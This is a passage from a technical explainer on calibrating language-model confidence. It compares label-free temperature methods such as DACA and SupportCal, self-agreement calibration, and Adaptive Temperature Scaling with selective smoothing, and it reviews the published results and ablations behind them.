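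### Using some of the disagreements

DACA fits its temperature on the questions where the two models agree, then applies it to all questions. The fit leaves out many questions. In *SupportCal*, the median disagreement rate was 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA. The omitted questions are probably also harder, since two models are more likely to differ when neither knows the answer.

Suppose the models agree on 70% of questions, and the tuned model gets 75% of those right but only 40% of the rest. If the fit sets the tuned model's confidence to 75% on every question, it is calibrated on the agreements but 35 points overconfident on the disagreements, and 10.5 points overconfident overall.

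Another effect works in the opposite direction. An answer is more likely to be right when a second capable model also gives it. A base model that is calibrated over all questions will therefore tend to be underconfident on the questions where the two models agree, and a temperature matched to its confidence on those questions will be too high. Which effect is larger varies from case to case.

In one *SupportCal* experiment, the researchers added disagreements back into the fit a few at a time, with the same weight as agreements. On both MedMCQA and MathQA, the average ECE fell until about half of the disagreements were back in, then rose as the share approached 100%. Since disagreements push the temperature up, DACA's temperature was apparently too low for many of these models, and the temperature fitted on all questions was too high.

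The SupportCal method gives each disagreement a weight between 0 and 1. It first divides the base model's probability for the tuned model's choice by its probability for its own top choice. In the four-option example where the tuned model switches to B, this ratio is 30%/50%, or 0.6. The method then multiplies it by the average of the same ratio in one or more unrelated base models. If that average is 0.5, the question gets a weight of 0.3. A disagreement therefore counts for more when the base models gave the tuned model's choice almost as much probability as their own. SupportCal lowered the average ECE to 5.1% on MedMCQA and 5.7% on MathQA, at most about two points better than DACA, but it requires running several extra base models once on the calibration questions.

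### When the base model is a poor reference

All of these methods assume that the base model's confidence is roughly right on the new task. When it isn't, the error passes into the fitted temperature, and nobody can detect it without labels.

For closed models such as GPT-4o, the matching base model isn't public, so Luo and colleagues used small open base models instead. GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA was 21.2% before correction.

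| Base model used as reference | Its own ECE | GPT-4o's ECE with DACA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.4% | 7.0% |

The better-calibrated references gave slightly better results, but the reference's own calibration error mattered less than one might expect. Even with Gemma, a third of GPT-4o's error remained. One likely reason is that GPT-4o is more capable than the reference. Its accuracy is presumably higher than a 12-billion-parameter model's confidence, even on questions where the two agree, so matching that confidence would make GPT-4o underconfident.

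The substitution also means that the method uses the small model as an independent estimate of how hard the questions are. Matching a small model from another company can't reverse GPT-4o's preference training, because that model contains no trace of it.

Tan and colleagues tested base models on free-form answers by feeding the tuned model's answer to its base model and using the average token probability as the confidence. This involves no temperature, but it tests the reference directly. On TriviaQA, the ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.031 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.212 to 0.027 for OLMo 2 7B. On Natural Questions, the base models' confidence was still off by 0.23 to 0.32 for all three models tested. The base models were better calibrated than the tuned ones on both datasets, but their good calibration on TriviaQA did not carry over to Natural Questions.

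In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) studied nine reasoning models on mathematics and factual questions and found that confidence derived from a paired base model was poorly calibrated. One possible explanation is the problem described earlier for option probabilities. After a long chain of reasoning, any model that has the chain in its input may assign the final answer a probability close to 1.

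Zollo and colleagues use the model's agreement with itself instead. They sample two responses to each unlabelled question and record whether the final answers match. One pair of responses is weak evidence about a single question, but across many questions with similar confidence, the share of matches estimates how often the model repeats its answer. They then fit a rising step function from the original confidence to this share, so the model needs to generate only one response per question at deployment. One could also label matches as right and mismatches as wrong, then fit a temperature to these labels with the log-odds formula.

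Either way, the model's confidence is calibrated to its consistency, which can differ from its accuracy. A model that repeats its answer 90% of the time and is right 70% of the time would remain 20 points overconfident. Zollo and colleagues report that consistency tracked accuracy across their 36 combinations of model and dataset, and that the method substantially reduced calibration error. It would still assign high confidence to a wrong answer that a model gives consistently.

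### Choosing between Thermometer and DACA

The two methods need different things and can fail for different reasons.

| | Thermometer | DACA |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Many, from other tasks | None |
| Access to the tuned model | Hidden states | Option probabilities |
| Other model needed | A small network, trained in advance | A base model, during fitting only |
| Main assumption | The new task resembles the training tasks | The base model's confidence is right where the two models agree |

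The choice of method often depends on what access is available. Thermometer needs hidden states, which commercial interfaces don't normally return, so it can't be used on most closed models unless an open model from the same family can stand in. DACA needs only the option log-probabilities from the tuned model, but it also needs a good base model that can answer in the same format. Some developers release only the tuned version of an open model, and substituting another base model brings the problems seen with GPT-4o.

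When a team could use either Thermometer or DACA, the published results don't show which is better. Luo and colleagues excluded methods that require labelled data and extra training, such as Thermometer, from their comparison, and they tested newer models than Shen and colleagues did. In principle, Thermometer can learn about overconfidence that the tuned model shares with its base model, because its training labels record whether the tuned model was right. DACA would copy that overconfidence. DACA has the advantage when the new task is unlike any labelled one, since it adapts to whatever questions the team supplies.

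A team with labelled data from a few other tasks can test either method by holding out one task at a time, as with a shared temperature. It can also run both methods on the new task. Because the methods use different information, similar temperatures are some reassurance, while very different ones are a reason to collect labels before relying on either.

Even a few labels can reveal a gross error, though in the MMLU experiments fewer than about 30 were too few to fit a better temperature than Thermometer's. With a hundred labels, the standard error is about five points. That is small enough to catch a failure as large as DACA's 17% on Gemma-3-27B, if most of it is overconfidence, but far too large to distinguish DACA from SupportCal.

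## Predicting a separate temperature for each token

Thermometer and DACA produce one temperature for a whole task, while token-adaptive methods predict one at every position from the model's hidden states. If a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", such a method could leave its confidence in "of" alone and lower its confidence in "Sydney". The best-known method, Adaptive Temperature Scaling (ATS), calibrated 2023 chat models much better than a single temperature fitted on the same text. In later comparisons on newer models, a single temperature fitted to the task usually did as well or better.

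### How Adaptive Temperature Scaling works

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, designed ATS to address the problem described earlier. When a temperature is fitted on ordinary text, predictable words dominate the fit and leave the model overconfident on the tokens that carry an answer.

ATS adds a small network, called a head, to the finished model. The head is one transformer layer of the same design as the layers in the language model. It reads the last hidden states of the current position and all earlier ones, and outputs one number $u_t$ for each position $t$. The exponential of this number multiplies the logits:

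$$\mathbf{q}_t = \text{softmax}\left(e^{u_t}\,\mathbf{z}_t\right), \qquad T_t = e^{-u_t}.$$

The exponential of the output is always positive and acts as an inverse temperature. An output of 0 leaves the logits unchanged, and an output of −0.69 halves them, which is equivalent to a temperature of 2.

Xie and colleagues trained the head on Alpaca instructions with answers written by GPT-4, and left the language model's weights unchanged. At each position in an answer, the loss compares the scaled probabilities with the token GPT-4 wrote next, so a sensible synonym counts as an error.

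Two passes over this data took about six hours on one L40 GPU for Llama-2-7B-Chat. With the head added, a forward pass took 1.12 seconds instead of 1.04. The head has about 200 million weights, roughly 30 times as many as Thermometer's network, but it adds only one layer to the model's 32.

Like any temperature, a per-token temperature can't change multiple-choice accuracy or the text a model writes by always taking the top token. It does change text sampled from the scaled probabilities. Xie and colleagues avoided this by sampling free-form answers from the uncorrected model and then computing the corrected probabilities of the same text. They used the average of those token probabilities as the confidence.

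### Selective smoothing

The second part of ATS is its loss function. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, scaled probabilities $q_i$ and correct token $y$, the loss at one position is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\,\log q_y & \text{if the top token is correct,} \\[4pt] -\dfrac{\alpha}{V}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{V} \log q_i & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

When the top token is correct, the loss is the usual NLL and pushes the temperature down. When the top token is wrong, the loss does not depend on which token is correct and is lowest when all tokens are equally probable, so it pushes the temperature up. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two cases. Xie and colleagues call this selective smoothing and use $\alpha = 0.5$.

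Like Thermometer's network, the head can learn only an average over positions that look alike. Suppose the top token is correct at a share $a$ of such positions. The average loss is then

$$-(1-\alpha)\,a\,\log q_{\text{top}} \;-\; \frac{\alpha(1-a)}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\log q_i.$$

If the head could choose any distribution it liked, the minimum would come when each probability is proportional to the total weight on its logarithm. The weights add up to $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha(1-a)$. The top token's weight is $(1-\alpha)a$ plus a term divided by $V$, which is negligible for a large vocabulary. The best top probability is therefore

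$$p^* = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,a}{(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,(1-a)}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$ this equals $a$, so the top token's confidence matches its accuracy. Any other $\alpha$ multiplies the correct odds by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 9 at $\alpha = 0.1$. The table compares the formula with the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on MMLU.

| $\alpha$ | $p^*$ when 50% are correct | $p^*$ when 80% are correct | ECE on MMLU | Brier score on MMLU |
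|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 97% | 0.197 | 0.254 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 94% | 0.172 | 0.243 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 90% | 0.151 | 0.236 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 86% | 0.134 | 0.231 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% | 0.125 | 0.227 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 73% | 0.113 | 0.224 |

The formula predicts underconfidence at $\alpha = 0.6$, but calibration on MMLU was still improving at that value. Xie and colleagues kept $\alpha = 0.5$ because 0.6 worsened results on TriviaQA, and they did not test values above 0.6 because the model was becoming underconfident.

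### What a temperature does with this loss

A real head can't choose any distribution, because it controls only the temperature. Setting the slope of the loss to zero, as for the ordinary fit earlier, gives the condition

$$\sum_i q_i z_i = p^* z_{\text{top}} + (1-p^*)\,\bar z,$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit over the whole vocabulary. With plain NLL, also called cross-entropy, $a$ replaces $p^*$ and the average logit of the correct tokens that the model missed replaces $\bar z$. Those tokens usually have much higher logits than the average word in the vocabulary. At $\alpha = 0.5$, selective smoothing therefore asks for a lower average logit than cross-entropy does, and so for a higher temperature.

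Suppose a model answering a two-option question assigns logits of 20 to A, 15 to B and 0 to each of 100,000 other tokens. Suppose also that A is correct on 80% of such questions and B on the rest.

| Criterion | Temperature | A | B | All other tokens | A, counting only the two letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.02% | 99.3% |
| Cross-entropy | 1.37 | 93% | 2% | 4% | 97% |
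| Selective smoothing, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.55 | 78% | 3% | 19% | 96% |
| Calibrated letters | 3.61 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 80% |

Selective smoothing brings A's probability close to 80% by moving probability to tokens that were never plausible answers. But a multiple-choice evaluation rescales the letters' probabilities to sum to 1, which discards the probability that was moved and leaves A at 96%. This may be why MMLU benefited from an $\alpha$ above 0.5. Real logits are less uniform than these, so the size of the effect will differ.

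Xie and colleagues explain the advantage over cross-entropy differently. Cross-entropy can make a model more confident at a position where its top token is wrong. For example, the top token might have a probability of 40% and the correct token 30%, with thousands of unlikely tokens sharing the rest. Lowering the temperature raises both leading probabilities, so the NLL falls. With selective smoothing, lowering the temperature never reduces the loss at a position where the top token is wrong. It can still produce overconfidence overall, as the low values of $\alpha$ in the table show.

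### Results on older chat models

Xie and colleagues tested three chat models from 2023 on MMLU and two free-form datasets. They fitted the single temperature by minimizing cross-entropy on the same GPT-4 answers.

| Model | Test | ECE at $T = 1$ | ECE, one temperature | ECE, ATS | Brier, one temperature | Brier, ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 | 0.295 | 0.227 |
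| | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.224 | 0.217 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 | 0.463 | 0.264 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 | 0.308 | 0.303 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 | 0.262 | 0.188 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 | 0.235 | 0.211 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 | 0.185 | 0.200 |
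| | TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 | 0.418 | 0.267 |

ATS had a lower ECE than the single temperature in all nine rows, often by a wide margin. It learned from instructions unrelated to the tests, so its benefit carried over to new tasks and a new format. This is an advantage over the single temperatures fitted on Alpaca, which did poorly on exam questions in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

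The gains are less consistent on TriviaQA, where ATS barely helped Qwen and did no better than a single temperature for the 13B Llama. For Llama, the two methods had almost the same ECE, but the Brier score was 0.185 with a single temperature and 0.200 with ATS, which was also the score with no correction. ATS probably made the confidences worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which offset its better calibration.

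On TruthfulQA, the ECE of the smaller Llama fell by more than half, but its Brier score of 0.264 is still worse than the 0.25 it would get by reporting 50% confidence on every question. The model got 32% of the questions right, and reporting 32% confidence on all of them would score 0.218.

### How much of the gain comes from the loss

The comparison in the table changes two things, because ATS uses a separate temperature for each token and a different loss. The researchers separated the effects of these two changes for Llama-2-7B-Chat on MMLU with an ablation, in which they swapped out one part of the method at a time.

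| Correction | Loss | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.298 | 0.313 |
| One temperature | Cross-entropy | 0.270 | 0.295 |
| ATS | Cross-entropy | 0.226 | 0.269 |
| ATS | Label smoothing | 0.149 | 0.236 |
| ATS | Selective smoothing | 0.125 | 0.227 |

ATS lowers the ECE by 0.173. Moving from one temperature to a temperature for each token accounts for 0.044 of this, and changing the loss accounts for 0.101. Label smoothing, which mixes some of the uniform distribution into the target at every position whether or not the model was right, achieves three quarters of the loss's contribution. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from raising temperatures generally, and a smaller part from raising them selectively.

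The design of the head matters less. Replacing the transformer layer with a linear function of the current hidden state, which needs only about 4,000 weights, gave an ECE of 0.140 and still achieved 91% of the full improvement.

These figures also suggest that predictable connecting words aren't the only reason temperatures fitted on ordinary text fail on exams. If they were, a head that can treat them separately should have removed most of the error with plain cross-entropy, but it removed less than a quarter. Either the head couldn't recognise the exam letters as answer tokens, or GPT-4's answers contain few tokens on which these models are as overconfident as they are on exams.

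The ablation doesn't include a single temperature fitted with selective smoothing, so it can't show how much the head would add if both methods used the better loss. As a rough comparison, Shen and colleagues fitted a single temperature on other exam subjects and reduced the same model's ECE on MMLU to 0.119. They averaged ECE over subjects, which usually gives a higher figure than pooling all the questions. One temperature probably matches ATS on this test if it is fitted on labelled questions in the right format, though ATS didn't need such questions.

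Evidence from classifiers is mixed. Tao and colleagues predicted a temperature for each input from four summaries of the logits, such as the top probability and its margin over the second-highest. This method, trained with NLL on majority labels, did no better than a single temperature in any of eight settings, and it raised the ECE of one language classifier from 11.6% to 13.1%. Keeping a single temperature but smoothing the labels gave a relative reduction in ECE of between 9% and 77%. Annotators disagreed in all of these settings, so smoothing had an obvious error to correct.

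In contrast, *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that AdaTS, which sets a temperature for each input, beat a single temperature in 14 of 15 combinations of image classifier and dataset. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, it reduced the average calibration error from 5.2% to 3.1%. Adaptive temperatures can therefore help without selective smoothing. However, an image classifier makes one meaningful prediction per input, so its training data contains nothing like connecting words.

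### One temperature against ATS for semantic confidence

Xie and colleagues left open how ATS would work with measures based on meaning. Lamb and colleagues tested this on three newer models, using semantic confidence, the share of sampled answers with the same meaning. They fitted each method on about 60,000 questions from a dataset and tested it on 2,000 others from the same dataset. They tried both ATS and the single temperature with cross-entropy and with selective smoothing at four values of $\alpha$. For each method, they kept the version with the best Brier score on separate validation questions.

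The table gives the calibration error when confidence is the largest group's share of ten samples. The labels for the two fixed temperatures are the paper's own.

| Dataset | Model | Fixed, labelled $T = 1$ | Fixed, labelled $T = 0.5$ | One fitted temperature | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 | 0.084 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 | 0.204 |
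| | Ministral 8B | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 | 0.152 |
| Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 | 0.149 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 | 0.315 |
| | Ministral 8B | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 | 0.139 |

A single fitted temperature had a much lower error than ATS in all six rows. The labels of the two fixed temperatures, 0.5 and 1, appear to be swapped, because the fitted temperatures for this measure lie between 1.18 and 2.41. These models' output distributions therefore need flattening, and 0.5 should do worse than 1. If the labels are swapped, ATS was worse than no correction (a temperature of 1) in four of the six rows and hardly better in the other two.

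On SQuAD, where there was little calibration error to correct, the methods differed more in how well they separated right from wrong answers. For Qwen, the entropy of the answer groups had an AUROC of 0.780 with one temperature and 0.579 with ATS.

The single temperature clearly did better overall, but ATS did better in some comparisons. For Llama, ATS had the better Brier score on SQuAD, at 0.058 against 0.067. On TriviaQA, it was slightly ahead on two of the seven measures of semantic confidence, both of which combine the number of samples with their probabilities.

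### Are filler tokens to blame?

Lamb and colleagues attribute the result to filler tokens such as punctuation and common function words. A head with millions of weights can reduce its loss by fitting these tokens closely and the others poorly, but a single temperature lacks the capacity to do this. As evidence, they report that ATS often reached near-zero training loss, while the single temperature had a higher training loss but gave better semantic confidence.

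This evidence is indirect. A near-zero loss also implies that the top token is rarely wrong. Wherever it is wrong, the correct token has a probability of at most one half at any temperature, so the NLL at that position is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If the top token were wrong at 10% of positions, the average loss would be at least 0.07. Under selective smoothing, the loss at each position where the top token is wrong is at least $\alpha \ln V$, which is nearly 6 for a vocabulary of 100,000 at $\alpha = 0.5$.

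A loss near zero therefore implies that the model's top token was correct almost everywhere in the text being fitted. This supports the claim that easy tokens dominated the training, but it is hard to reconcile with fitting only on short answers to difficult questions, since Qwen got 33% of Natural Questions right. The paper doesn't break down the loss or the predicted temperatures by type of token. That breakdown would show whether the head had fitted the filler well and the names and dates badly.

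### Ideal temperatures and learned ones

Token-adaptive scaling can only work if the hidden states contain enough information to predict the temperature each token needs. *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Zuo et al., 2026) measured how much of the possible gain learned heads could capture, in a setting that needs no labelled answers.

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small draft model propose several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. If the draft model gives token $x$ a probability of $q(x)$ and the large model gives it $p(x)$, the chance that the large model accepts a proposed token is

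$$\sum_x \min\bigl(p(x), q(x)\bigr).$$

Suppose the large model gives two tokens 90% and 10%, and the draft model gives them 60% and 40%. The acceptance rate is 60% + 10%, or 70%. Lowering the draft model's temperature to 0.5 changes its probabilities to 69% and 31% and raises the acceptance rate to 79%. The rules for accepting and replacing tokens guarantee that the final text still follows the large model's distribution.

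Most of the draft models that Liu and colleagues tested were underconfident compared with their large models, whereas preference tuning usually makes models overconfident. The table shows the average number of tokens gained per check, which they estimated by replaying saved text. EAGLE-3, DFlash and DSpark are types of draft model.

| Draft temperature | GPT-OSS-120B, EAGLE-3 | GPT-OSS-120B, DFlash | Qwen3.6-35B, DSpark |
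|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 1$ | 3.07 | 3.63 | 4.07 |
| One per task | 3.51 | 4.08 | 4.48 |
| Best learned head, one per token | 3.52 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| Ideal, one per token | 4.06 | 4.76 | 4.92 |

The ideal row shows the result of picking the best of nine temperatures at every position. In all three cases, the further gain over one temperature per task is larger than the gain from introducing that temperature. The learned heads captured at most 5% of the further gain, and for Qwen they were slightly worse than one temperature per task.

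A perfect choice at each token between just two settings, $T = 1$ and always proposing the top token, would capture 70% to 76% of the further gain. Heads trained to make that choice did clearly worse than using one temperature per task. Giving the most probable tokens their own temperatures by rank didn't help either, even after a search through 1.7 million combinations.

The ideal row overstates what any head could achieve because it uses the large model's probabilities for the token being drafted, and a head has to predict the temperature before seeing them. The problem is more extreme for calibration, where the ideal temperature for a single token depends on whether the top choice is right, so any apparent gain from using that temperature comes from knowing the answer.

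The heads were also much smaller than the one in ATS, either linear or with a middle layer of 8 or 32 units. Their training data came from only 1,660 requests across eight tasks. Larger heads might do better, though a linear head achieved most of the benefit in the ablation on MMLU.

### Explaining the conflict

The two main studies of ATS differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Xie and colleagues | Lamb and colleagues |
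|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 2 7B and 13B, Qwen 7B | Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Text used for fitting | General instructions | Questions from the test dataset |
| Loss for the single temperature | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy or selective smoothing |
| Confidence in a free-form answer | Average token probability | Share of samples with the same meaning |
| Model that writes the answers | Uncorrected | Corrected |

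The results probably conflict mostly because of the text and loss used to fit the single temperature. Xie and colleagues compared ATS with a single temperature fitted on general instructions with cross-entropy, and both choices put it at a disadvantage. Lamb and colleagues avoided both problems. The speculative-decoding results are consistent with this explanation, because the single temperature was also fitted on the same task there, and the learned heads added almost nothing to it.

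How confidence is measured also matters, particularly with selective smoothing. In the two-letter example, the smoothing loss gave 19% of the probability to irrelevant tokens. This does no harm when a researcher only rescales the letters or rescores a finished answer. If the model samples its answers from the corrected probabilities, however, almost one in five would begin with an irrelevant token. ATS with strong smoothing would then produce poor samples, but weakening the smoothing would lose the part of the method that helped most on MMLU.

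Differences between the models are harder to assess, because no model appears in both studies. They may matter less than they seem to, since TriviaQA is the only dataset the studies share, and even on the older models ATS had a clear advantage there in only one of three cases. The strong results for ATS come mostly from MMLU and TruthfulQA, which Lamb and colleagues didn't test. Training may also have differed, since they used a learning rate one fifth of the original and tried no other.

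A direct test would fit both methods on the same text with the same loss, once on general instructions and once on questions from the task, and score them with both measures of confidence. Until someone runs this test, a team with labelled questions from its own task has little reason to start with ATS. The case for ATS is stronger when a team has only general instruction data, access to the hidden states and a multiple-choice task. Even then, the first comparison to make is with a single temperature fitted by selective smoothing on the same data. The original experiments left out this comparison, and fitting the single temperature takes almost no compute.
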